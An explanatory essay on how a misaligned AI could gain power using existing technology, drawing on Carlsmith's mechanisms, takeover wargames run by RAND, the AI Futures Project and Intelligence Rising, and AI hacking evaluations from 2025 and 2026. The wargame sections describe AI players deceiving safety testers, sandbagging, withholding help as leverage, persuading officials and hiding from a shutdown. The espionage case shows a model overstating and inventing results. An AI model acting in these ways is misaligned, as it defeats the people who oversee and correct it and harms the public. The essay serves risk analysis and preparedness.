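# How a misaligned AI might gain power with existing technology: hacking, investment and public opinion

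## The question and its assumptions

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power over human affairs and humans cannot take it back. Most of the argument about it concerns whether advanced systems would have goals that set them against people. A further, more practical question is how they would get the power. An AI system is software that runs on chips in a data centre, takes in text and images, and puts out text, code and commands. It has no body and legally owns nothing. To take over, it would have to gain control of money, machines and people, and anyone who thinks this is possible should be able to explain roughly how.

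Philosophers, forecasters and many amateurs on internet forums have tried to explain how a misaligned AI might gain power, often assuming it can use only technology that already exists or nearly does. They have listed possible mechanisms and written scenarios, and the policy research organisation RAND has had people play out such a crisis as a tabletop exercise.

### What the words mean

A *misaligned AI* is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. An AI can cause harm without being misaligned. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market but loses it by guessing a share price wrongly. Its designers did not intend the loss, but the system had the goal they wanted and was bad at reaching it. Carlsmith compares this kind of failure to an employee giving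 a bad presentation, and misaligned behaviour, which is competent, to an employee stealing from the company.

*Power-seeking* means acting to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. Much misaligned behaviour is not power-seeking. Suppose designers want a system to supply electricity to towns A and B, but a flaw in its goals leads it to supply only town A in certain storms. The people of town B may suffer badly, but this isn't power-seeking, because the system has acquired nothing. It would be power-seeking if the system broke into outside computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid. Carlsmith cites a rudimentary case in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of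 sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but the AIs learned to grab the blocks and ramps and lock them in place. As Carlsmith notes, it is unclear how much planning lay behind this.

A *rogue AI* is a misaligned AI that runs and acts outside any person's or organisation's control. A takeover could involve a single rogue AI that rules the world, or many systems that compete and bargain with each other, provided that humans as a group no longer have a say. Carlsmith compares humans in this situation to chimpanzees, which are no better off for the fact that no single human institution governs the planet.

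Studies of how a misaligned AI might gain power assume that it would want to. That assumption is disputed. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that even if power would help an AI with most goals, it does not follow that the AI would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

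Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe by 2070 has six premises. The question of how an AI could gain power bears mainly on the fifth, which holds that the power-seeking of some AI systems would grow until it had permanently disempowered more or less all of humanity. He put the probability of all six premises being true at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year later. A reader could accept the first four premises, including what they say about motive, and still reject the fifth.

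### Why existing technology only

The best-known early story of how an AI might gain power came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In the story, an AI learns to design proteins and gets commercial laboratories and one bribed or deceived person to produce them. It uses these to develop molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, and can then make whatever it chooses. The story explains how software might act on the physical world, but it relies on a technology that nobody had, so anyone who doubts that such machines are possible has no reason to consider the rest of the argument.

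In April 2014 MIRI asked readers of LessWrong, a discussion forum much concerned with AI risk, for better accounts of how an AI might take over. Katja Grace (2014) made the request in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, though a colleague replied in the comments that she did not speak for everyone at the institute. She wanted routes by which an AI could get from an internet-connected computer to control of substantial physical resources or manufacturing. They had to be plausible given the technology that normal scientists would expect within 15 years, which means by 2029. She wanted them for both preparation and persuasion, and wrote that concrete pictures of doom are "probably more motivating grounds for concern than abstract arguments".

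The second reason annoyed some readers. A commenter called Lumifer answered that this was a request for scary stories, and that anyone who wanted analysis should start with a couple of pages on the assumed level of technology, the energy and computing hardware the AI needs, and its motives. Another commenter proposed a story set in 1920, in which an AI earns money by doing arithmetic over the telephone. No human clerk can compete, so the AI comes to do the sums for every large company and takes over the world.

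The joke contains a serious objection. A spreadsheet would have been a superpower in 1920, but everyone could have one by the time anyone could build it. A story that gives the AI a future ability but leaves the rest of the world unchanged will always end in takeover. Limiting the AI to existing technology partly answers this objection, because other people have that technology too, and its costs and the defences against it are on record. But the AI in the story may still use ordinary tools with a skill that nobody else has, and the outcome then depends on how much skill the author gives it.

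The thread produced most of the ideas that later authors have worked on. One commenter thought an AI would most likely gain power by exploiting security flaws to spread from computer to computer. Another pictured it slowly building a successful, legal business. A third suggested it could grow rich on the financial markets, or give advice so good that anyone who ignored it fell behind. The replies were often better than the proposals. One reader pointed out that Stuxnet, the malware said to have ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, did not let the attackers use the Iranian nuclear programme. Another asked whether an AI at the head of a company would control it or would have only the freedom that goes with the job. A chief executive can negotiate a merger, for example, but cannot order a team of scientists to make nerve gas.

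### Carlsmith's mechanisms and their constraints

Carlsmith's report lists eleven factors and mechanisms that could bear on an AI's bid for power, partly to make the idea concrete and partly to show where such a bid might stall. He calls getting from "seeks power" to "gets/keeps power", especially on a large scale, "non-trivial".

| Mechanism | What it would give the AI | Constraint that Carlsmith names |
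|---|---|---|
| Capability enhancement | New skills, or more of the old ones | Needs computing power, data, and trial and error at real-world speed |
| Secrecy | Time before anyone reacts | Monitoring by governments, firms and laboratories; factories are hard to hide |
| Hacking | Computers, money, information, automated plant | Skill counts only relative to the defences of the day |
| Compute (processing power) | More copies, faster running, training of new AIs | Others want it too; chip plants cost billions and take time |
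| Financial resources | Whatever is for sale | Starting position, ability, competition |
| Automated infrastructure | Physical action | Much harder where the plant still needs human workers |
| Human labour | Hands, through pay, promises, persuasion or threats | Depends on how easily the AI can get people to work for it |
| Social influence | Friendlier politics and law, weaker institutions | None given |
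| Technology development | Better hardware, manufacturing, weapons | Laboratories, workers, experiments, time |
| Coordination | Copies that share information better than human groups do | None given |
| Destructive capacity | Threats, coercion, at worst extinction | None given |

In discussing social influence, Carlsmith mentions Russia's intervention in the 2016 US election, lobbying, and the sowing of mistrust, but does not examine how well such efforts work.

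He does note that in every row, whether a bid for power succeeds depends on the opposition as well as on the AI, and that the opposition will change over time. A world that can build such systems will probably also have better ways to detect and restrain them, including some built with AI, and a misaligned system may have to contend with other misaligned systems that have different goals. This is a reason to doubt any scenario that puts a future AI in today's world, and to be careful with evidence from past attacks, which met the defences of their own time.

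80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, based a shorter list on Carlsmith's in *What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?* The list has seven techniques: hacking, gaining financial resources, persuading or coercing people, gaining broader social influence, developing new technology, scaling up the system's own capabilities, and developing destructive capacity. The article leaves out most of Carlsmith's constraints. It says an AI with highly advanced capabilities seems likely to be able to hack almost any system on Earth, a much stronger claim than Carlsmith makes. It also adds a precedent, the theft of $624 million from the Ronin Network, a cryptocurrency system, which nobody noticed for six days. The theft shows that human attackers can already steal large sums unobserved, but it is weak evidence about whether a thief could keep the money or use it to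 gain power.

If an AI is limited to existing technology, the three most important entries on Carlsmith's list are hacking, money and social influence. An AI could begin on any of them from a computer with an internet connection. Several other entries depend on these three and would come later. An AI would have to buy, rent or steal computing power, hire or persuade human workers, and buy or hack into automated plant. Secrecy and coordination would help throughout but are not themselves ways to gain power. The restriction largely rules out new technology, and an AI would need some way to get weapons before it could use them. Hacking, money and influence are also easier to find evidence about, because thieves, traders and propagandists have long used them and it is possible to look up how far they got.

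Each route can go only as fast as its *rate-limiting factor*, the slowest or scarcest step, so we want to know what that step is. If a bakery's only oven turns out forty loaves an hour, the bakery needs a second oven to make more, however many people are kneading dough. Once the kneading falls behind the ovens, the number of bakers becomes the limit. An AI that can run in thousands of copies has plenty of capacity for thinking. But where a route depends on things like a chip plant under construction, an experiment that takes months, or a person who has to agree to something, more thinking helps only to the extent that it finds a way to do without them.

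### How able is the AI?

Two different questions go under the same name here, and people who do not say which they mean tend to talk past each other.

In the modest version, there are a great many copies of the AI, each about as good as a skilled human professional. An anonymous commenter on Grace's post suggested a similar "no magic" rule. Under this rule, the AI may have any skill that some human has had, makes no mistakes, never tires or loses heart, and can do any number of things at once. The commenter's definition of magic included nanotechnology, quick domination of the economy through the stock market, and total computing dominance through software bugs everywhere. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, has argued that the number of copies alone could be enough for the AI to gain power.

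The modest version is useful because we can check it against what large groups of capable people have managed to do. The comparison does not necessarily favour the AI. As Carlsmith points out, an AI could outperform the best individual workers without outperforming the best human organisations equipped with the best technology, which may include well-behaved AI.

In the other version, the AI is far more able than any human at most things that matter, so what humans have achieved is a poor guide to its limits. Yudkowsky's story is of this kind, as is a scenario that 80,000 Hours retells from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a self-improving system passes every safety test, goes online, makes the world richer, and then kills everyone. Carlsmith advises being slow to rule things out, because people cannot foresee all the options open to such a system. But he also says that "better than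 human" does not mean "arbitrarily capable", and that there is no reason to assume the AI would have every physically possible skill. A later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, notes that the classic analyses rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and by many different paths. Without that assumption, deciding whether to try becomes much harder for the AI too, since it might fail.

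A sceptical reader, commenting on the 80,000 Hours article, argued that a fast takeover would depend on an untested plan, since nobody has data on subjugating all of humanity at once. A slow takeover would leave time for other AIs with other goals to appear, and the AIs would threaten one another. The reader added that once people discovered the AI, it would face a conventional war against everyone else, and that it needs electricity to live while people do not. The first two points are good, and the second counts more against the modest version, because an AI without overwhelming ability has little choice but to go slowly. The point about electricity is weaker because people in today's cities could not survive without it, even though people did for most of history.

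As of late 2026, AI agents have roughly reached the modest version in parts of software work but not elsewhere. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks their *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart. The November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that take people far longer than earlier ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, though the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

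Models are weaker at judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. METR's test tasks are also self-contained, while most real work draws on earlier conversations and tacit knowledge, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The gap between benchmark results and real work may be large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that at 80 per cent success, estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times Google's. Since METR's tasks mostly involve software, its figures are more relevant to hacking than to trading or persuasion.

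## What happened when people played it out

METR's tests measure what a model can do on a set task, but whether an AI could gain power would also depend on how people responded. Testing the AI alone can't measure that, so several groups have had people act out the crisis in tabletop exercises, which are wargames played mostly by talking. Each player takes a role, such as a president, a company or the AI itself, and decides what to do as a facilitator describes events.

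The games differ in how much they leave open. In RAND's exercise, AI agents have already escaped and the players have to respond. In the game run by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, one player plays the AI and the story develops from there. In Intelligence Rising, a game by researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State, governments and companies race to build advanced AI, and nobody plays the AI.

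### RAND's Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months beginning in spring 2025. Each run took two hours and required no preparation. Players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. RAND set the story in late 2025 or early 2026 and told players to assume that technology, politics and known security weaknesses would be much as they were when the game was played.

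In the first turn, the players learn of a huge cyberattack on cyber-physical systems, meaning machines and plants that software controls. The targets include autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruptions across the country, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss what to recommend. The story then jumps forward a week, and they learn that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

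The four groups had 50 places between them. Current or former US government officials filled 17, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the rest. In the third group, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts and only one counted as a current or former official. The fourth consisted entirely of current or former officials, three of them very senior.

All four groups argued about who was behind the attack, because almost everything else depended on the answer.

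| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do | China's place in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and act first elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the AI spreads further | Necessary partner |

The United States can hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing to help it lock down the world's networks, so the players could not hedge between the two responses. A wrong guess in the first week about who was to blame might start a war with the country whose help was most needed. Players in every run wanted a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI, set up before any crisis. They also proposed measures that would make sense whoever was to blame: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and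 military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have got into, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

The players were also unsure what to shut down. Every group wanted to switch off infected machines but doubted that the government could do it on a large scale. They did not know which systems were most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. Any shutdown would need the cooperation of the companies that make and run the machines, including foreign ones. It would also do harm, and nobody could say how much. In the second turn, all the groups wanted to hit back at the AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

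Two groups debated whether the public could help. Some players thought civilians might destroy machines that could be dangerous, but others replied that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover, and neither group reached agreement. Players in only one run noticed that their plans relied on coordinating with companies and allies over telecommunications networks that the AI had probably compromised.

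Many players thought that if a rogue AI was behind the attack, an effective response might be nearly impossible. Their view is little evidence that an AI could take over, because it follows almost directly from the script. RAND had decided in advance that the agents would be everywhere by the second turn, so no player had to get them past the defences and shortages that Carlsmith lists, and no opposing player had a chance to stop them. Robot Insurgency tests the human response to a takeover attempt that has already gone well for the AI. It does not test whether software could seize factories around the world in a week, or keep one running after its workers had walked out. Smith and colleagues grant that it is unclear how a loss of control might come about, and say they chose to focus on it because people often describe the potential harm as very large.

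### Giving the AI a player

The AI Futures Project's games leave more to the players. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far exceed human ability. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises to write the scenario and has since used it as the starting point for further games, which can last six hours or more.

Steven Adler, an AI researcher, has described playing the AI in one of these games. A dozen people sat around a conference table, playing roles that included the US president, a chief of staff, and a single person representing everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI became more capable each round at the pace that *AI 2027* forecasts. Adler began by rolling dice for his character's values, because the project's staff, like Adler, think nobody yet knows how to make AI systems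 behave as intended. He rolled badly, and his AI, though not evil, had to choose its own survival whenever that conflicted with what was right for humanity.

Using dice to decide the AI's values is a sensible way to handle the disagreement over whether an AI would want power, because the players don't have to settle it before they start. But it also means we would learn little from the AI's win rate alone. If the designers made bad values more likely on a roll, more games would presumably end badly even though nothing about the real world had changed.

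No one seems to have published a tally of outcomes. Most public accounts come from players, who are more likely to write about a game if something memorable happened in it.

One such game took place in Washington, with well-known AI thinkers and people from government among the players. The AI went rogue openly, which gave the humans about as clear an early warning as they could hope for. They shut down AI around the world and unplugged all the servers. They still lost, because the shutdown took a few months of game time, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers.

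The game challenges the idea that we could simply turn a rogue AI off, but less strongly than it first appears, because the players never acted out their defeat. They largely agreed at the end that the hidden AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, perhaps by hacking, manipulating people or doing something they had not thought of. Their forecast also assumes that such a system could do much with a handful of machines, whereas Carlsmith counts computing power among the things an AI would need to acquire. The player who later recounted the game saw another problem with the shutdown, which had removed every other AI that might have competed with the rogue one.

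Another player has compared two games that differed in which government took the danger seriously. In the first, the US administration was more worried about AI and more competent than the players actually expected it to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and the AIs won easily.

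The player attributes the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. When it proposed a pause, its alternative was to carry on and probably win the race, so China was glad to accept almost any deal that gave it a share in the future. In the second game, China had nothing comparable to offer an American government and a leading company that did not care about the risk of takeover. One person involved in the game thought China could have played more boldly, though it had little time because the story began only about nine months before AI far surpassed humans.

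Two games are too few to show that this made the difference. The AI's values were drawn at random for each game, and the players may have been more skilled in one than in the other. The argument about bargaining power is good, but it doesn't depend on the results of the games.

The AIs won "Optimal China" in large part through persuasion. The AI was strongly power-seeking but kept within some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests found nothing wrong because they looked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would not have engaged in. Past a certain point, everyone with any power had to have AI advisers, and the AIs exploited every conflict between humans. The player concluded that an AI could in effect take over by persuasion fairly early in the game, when it was very persuasive but not yet superhuman, but was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones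 in these games. That doubt matters a great deal because a game cannot test it, since the facilitator decides whether a minister has been won over.

The game also bears on the objection that many AIs with different goals would hold one another back. A commenter argued that a game with only a few AI factions was unrealistic, because copies of one model given different instructions would amount to thousands or millions of separate AIs. A participant replied that the game allowed for very many factions, but that the five largest controlled about 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The AIs that ordinary people used could cause trouble and raise warnings, but they did not change the outcome much. The number of AIs may therefore matter less than how evenly they share computing power. The game's designers also chose how these resources were distributed,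 although real computing power is concentrated in a few companies.

Some AI players do not seek power as fast as possible. In one game, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to build more capable successors because they did not think they could control them. Their logic is sound, because an AI with unusual goals has as much reason as its makers to fear a more capable system with different goals. It suggests that a misaligned AI might not take the step that most takeover stories rely on. But if one AI refuses, a rival company's AI may go ahead anyway, and the same concern keeps human developers racing. Refusing would also make little sense for an AI capable enough to solve the control problem.

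Other players have produced stranger behaviour. In one game, a Western AI with good intentions kept announcing that it was deliberately underperforming. The other Western players were horrified and thought it was misaligned. Its player explained afterwards that the AI had been trying to ensure a smooth transition. In another game, the Trump administration took control of the leading AI company, and the American AI refused to help make AI more capable until people it trusted were in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. One player in that game did not think it was realistic, because the AI had started with an optimistic mix of values.

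These episodes are good at showing that something could happen for understandable reasons, but they are poor evidence about what a highly capable AI would do, because a person has to think of every move. Adler says that he is not a superintelligence and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's, in which case the games understate what such an AI could do. They can also overstate it. When the players in Washington could not say how the hidden AI would win, they gave it the victory anyway, because they assumed it would think of something. A human player is better suited to playing the human-level version of the AI, although even then one person has a few minutes to plan for thousands of copies.

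### Intelligence Rising

The longest record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game that is much more informative about the people a rogue AI would face than about what the AI would do. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, which three of them facilitated between September 2020 and July 2024.

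Most games had 8 to 12 players, in teams that represented the US and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions, of any kind the players think of, and decides which research to fund. It can keep either choice secret. The game tracks each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power. Research advances along a chart of future technologies towards what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

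The version in the journal *Futures*, Gruetzemacher (2025), reports that teams typically spied on each other from the start, and that stealing trained AI models or the secrets behind them was among the most common events. Companies often told governments how important safety was, then cut corners as they neared the goal. In quite a few games, the side that was behind in the race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, but war never improved the outcome. In a few games, the players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but when the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply, usually at least one chose to cheat.

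In almost all of the 43 games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team that was about to deploy its system the chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team accepted, although many of the players knew about AI safety and some had argued for it throughout the game. The result probably overstates the danger, because a player who has spent several hours trying to win may be more reckless than a chief executive facing real consequences. But a few careless players are unlikely to explain why no team in any game chose to delay.

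The better endings usually came when the states coordinated early, and sometimes when players paused before anyone reached the most advanced level. That fits the AI Futures game in which a pause saved the humans, though the facilitators admit that such caution may be less realistic.

The games bear on Carlsmith's point that the success of any attempt to gain power depends on the opposition, though they don't show how an AI would gain it. If the games resemble reality, a misaligned AI would appear while the major governments were hacking each other and the leading companies were hiding their work, which would make it harder to notice a new adversary or agree on what to do about it. Several parties might also hold stolen copies of the same system.

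Players often refused to believe that a single company could become rich enough to control the future. The facilitators think this may be a realistic view of how markets work, but they also wonder whether it is a failure of imagination, and point to the power of the East India Company in the 1700s. A game cannot show which is right, but the players' resistance suggests that wealth may not turn into control as easily as a short story can make it seem.

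The game's design partly explains some of the recurring patterns. Gruetzemacher reports that governments nearly always reacted too late, and that the designers made a game in which companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. Players were free to act early and mostly did not, so the rules don't fully explain the pattern, but different rules might have produced less of it. The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, to jolt the players. Real progress turned out to be closer to the game than to their forecasts.

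The endings depend even more on the design. In nearly all the games that turned into a race, dice decided whether humanity survived. Even when the parties had agreed to slow down and nobody had cheated, the facilitator usually still rolled the dice, because the AI might still be unsafe. A count of good and bad endings would therefore partly reflect the odds the designers chose.

The three facilitators acknowledge that they also helped to design the game, judged which actions worked, and wrote up the results. They compared notes as they went along, so their views are not independent. They ruled differently on some important questions, such as how safe an advanced system was. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and had to rely more on memory for the others.

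The players were not typical either. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry a good deal about AI. The players were mostly young, well educated and well off, and came from Europe and North America. This makes it hard to interpret one of the more surprising findings, that China's government was typically more responsible and predictable than America's, because the games mostly reflect how Western players imagine a Chinese government. The facilitators noticed that many players were less comfortable playing China, though one person who asked for the part enjoyed it and ended up invading the United States. Even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to one of the other.

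### What the games are good for

The designers of these exercises can fairly reply to most of this that they are not trying to estimate probabilities. Rich Girven, writing for RAND after it had run 52 games across nine scenarios, describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". The number of games has since grown into the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, but more repetitions would not turn them into a forecast.

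Smith and colleagues argue that because nobody knows what form very advanced AI will take or what it will do, governments are more likely to react to particular crises than to deal with it mainly by making policy in advance. They say it is still possible to work out beforehand what governments would need in a crisis, for example by putting people into an invented one and recording what they ask for. For this purpose it does not matter much that RAND scripted the AI's success, because the exercise studies the response to a crisis rather than its cause.

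The useful results of Robot Insurgency are the gaps in preparation it exposed. The officials and analysts who played it did not know how to trace the attack quickly, had no list of what to switch off, and had no plan for an opponent that was not a state. We should be a little careful even with these results, because the players had two hours, no preparation and no real staff, and nearly a third of them were junior analysts. A plan might exist in some department without anyone in the room knowing. But the groups included former deputy secretaries and serving officials who work on AI policy, and a plan that people like that have not heard of may not be much use in the first week of a crisis.

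Later exercises exposed similar gaps without any rogue AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials played a cabinet facing a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using a fictional AI model that the cabinet's own government had backed. They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. International negotiations were too slow to help.

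RAND's European branch helped to run these sessions with the same method, so they are not fully independent support for the American ones. But they show that the gaps don't depend on the most disputed assumption in Robot Insurgency, that an AI could go rogue. Someone who thinks a rogue AI is a fantasy would still have reason to want faster attribution and a list of vulnerable systems, because both are also needed to respond to attacks by human criminals.

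Games can also reveal a hidden step in an argument. The players in Washington found that a plan to unplug the AI has to account for how long that takes and where the AI could go in the meantime. It is much riskier to conclude that a strategy is unworkable because no player tried it. When a reader suggested some alternative strategies to the AI Futures team, one member replied that none had come up in their games, and added that this might be because the players lacked imagination.

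To learn more, Smith and colleagues planned to run Robot Insurgency again with one thing changed, either letting players trace the attack quickly or setting the game in a country that had already invested in protecting its infrastructure. If players who could trace the attack quickly still could not agree on what to do, better attribution would matter less than the first four groups believed.

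## Breaking into computer systems

RAND's players faced an AI that had already broken into systems around the world, and most written takeover stories include a break-in near the beginning. An AI can break into a computer without anyone's consent, whereas it needs customers to earn money and an audience to change public opinion. Hacking also consists largely of reading and writing code, which current models do well.

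Carlsmith lists four things that hacking could give an AI: computers, money, information and automated plant. Information may be the most useful at the start, since it includes passwords to other systems and the plans of anyone who might try to stop the AI. Hacking can also yield money, as the Ronin theft showed. Compute is harder to steal than it sounds, because the leading models run on specialised chips that few homes or offices have. An AI that broke into ten thousand laptops might still be unable to run a full copy of itself. The chips are in data centres, whose owners rent them out by the hour and would probably notice unpaid use.

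An intruder's gains last only until the owner finds out and acts. A company that discovers a break-in can change its passwords, wipe the affected machines or take them offline. An AI that relied on stolen access would have to stay unnoticed or break into new systems faster than people could remove it.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in a program or its setup that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as reading private files. Large programs contain many vulnerabilities, and nobody knows how many. When a software maker learns of one, it writes a correction, called a *patch*, and sends it to users. Attackers who find one before the maker does can use it against everyone who runs the program. Once the patch is out, they can still use it against anyone who has not installed it.

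Patches can be hard to install. A hospital, for example, may have thousands of machines, including some that are too old to update and others that it cannot switch off. The race between attackers and defenders therefore depends both on how quickly software makers find their mistakes and on how quickly everyone else installs the patches.

### The 2025 espionage case

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed that somebody was using its coding agent to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group backed by the Chinese state, which targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into "a handful" of them, so most of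 the attempts probably failed.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. At times it carried out several operations a second. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, including the break-in and the choice of what to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval.

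The people's small share of the effort included every decision about whom to attack and why, so these figures don't show that the attack was nearly autonomous. A misaligned AI with its own goals could presumably have picked the targets and approved the plans itself. Checking the results was harder to do without people, because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

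Anthropic is the only source for these figures, and it could see only what the group did with Claude. It also promotes its models for cyber defence, which gives it some reason to exaggerate the threat. But it disclosed that Claude repeatedly made up results, which a company trying to exaggerate would be unlikely to do.

Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it identified them during a ten-day investigation. It could do this because Claude was running on a service Anthropic controlled. If a rogue AI were running on stolen or rented computers, its developer would have no account to close.

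### Tests in 2026

Models have become much better at hacking since then. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks a time horizon for hacking, as METR does for software work, but at 80 per cent success instead of 50. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the next two models it covered, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did considerably better than either trend.

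The tests then became too easy to give a reliable figure. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, the longest of which would take an expert 12 hours. AISI had also limited how much text each model could process per task, to keep the results comparable with older ones, so the models could have done better without that limit. The expert times are uncertain too, because AISI timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

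Attacking a whole organisation is much harder than completing a single task, so AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model can attack without harming anyone.

| Simulated network | Security | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Weak | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Weak | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 3 of 10 |
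| Zero Energy | Strong, but nobody on guard | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Strong, but nobody on guard | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | Strong, but nobody on guard | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In the two easier ranges, the model starts with a foothold inside the network. AISI intended the hardest range, Zero Energy, to remain challenging for a long time. It spent five months on the range with a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The network followed many of the practices that security experts recommend and had no planted weaknesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model took a median of 15.4 hours to complete the range, at a cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The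 models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold out for much longer.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. This caveat matters a good deal for estimating crime but less for assessing a rogue AI, which would not be running behind its developer's filters. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points to two other limitations that do matter for a rogue AI. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

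A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, cites a Stanford study in which an AI system outperformed most human professionals at certain kinds of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a network to check its security). The tests took place on live company networks, so the skill isn't confined to simulations. But authorised testers, unlike real attackers, don't have to fear the consequences of being caught.

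### The autumn of 2026

Criminals and governments began using these abilities more widely in the second half of 2026. In late November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the rise to automated attack software combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The software works fast, searches exhaustively and costs little to run. But the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the attacks exploited were new and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

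Businesses in Japan reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal information in the first 16 days of October, compared with 303 in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from about 10. The total for the previous fiscal year was 1,256. The count of people affected by leaks since April is about 260 million, roughly twice Japan's population, because many people were counted more than once.

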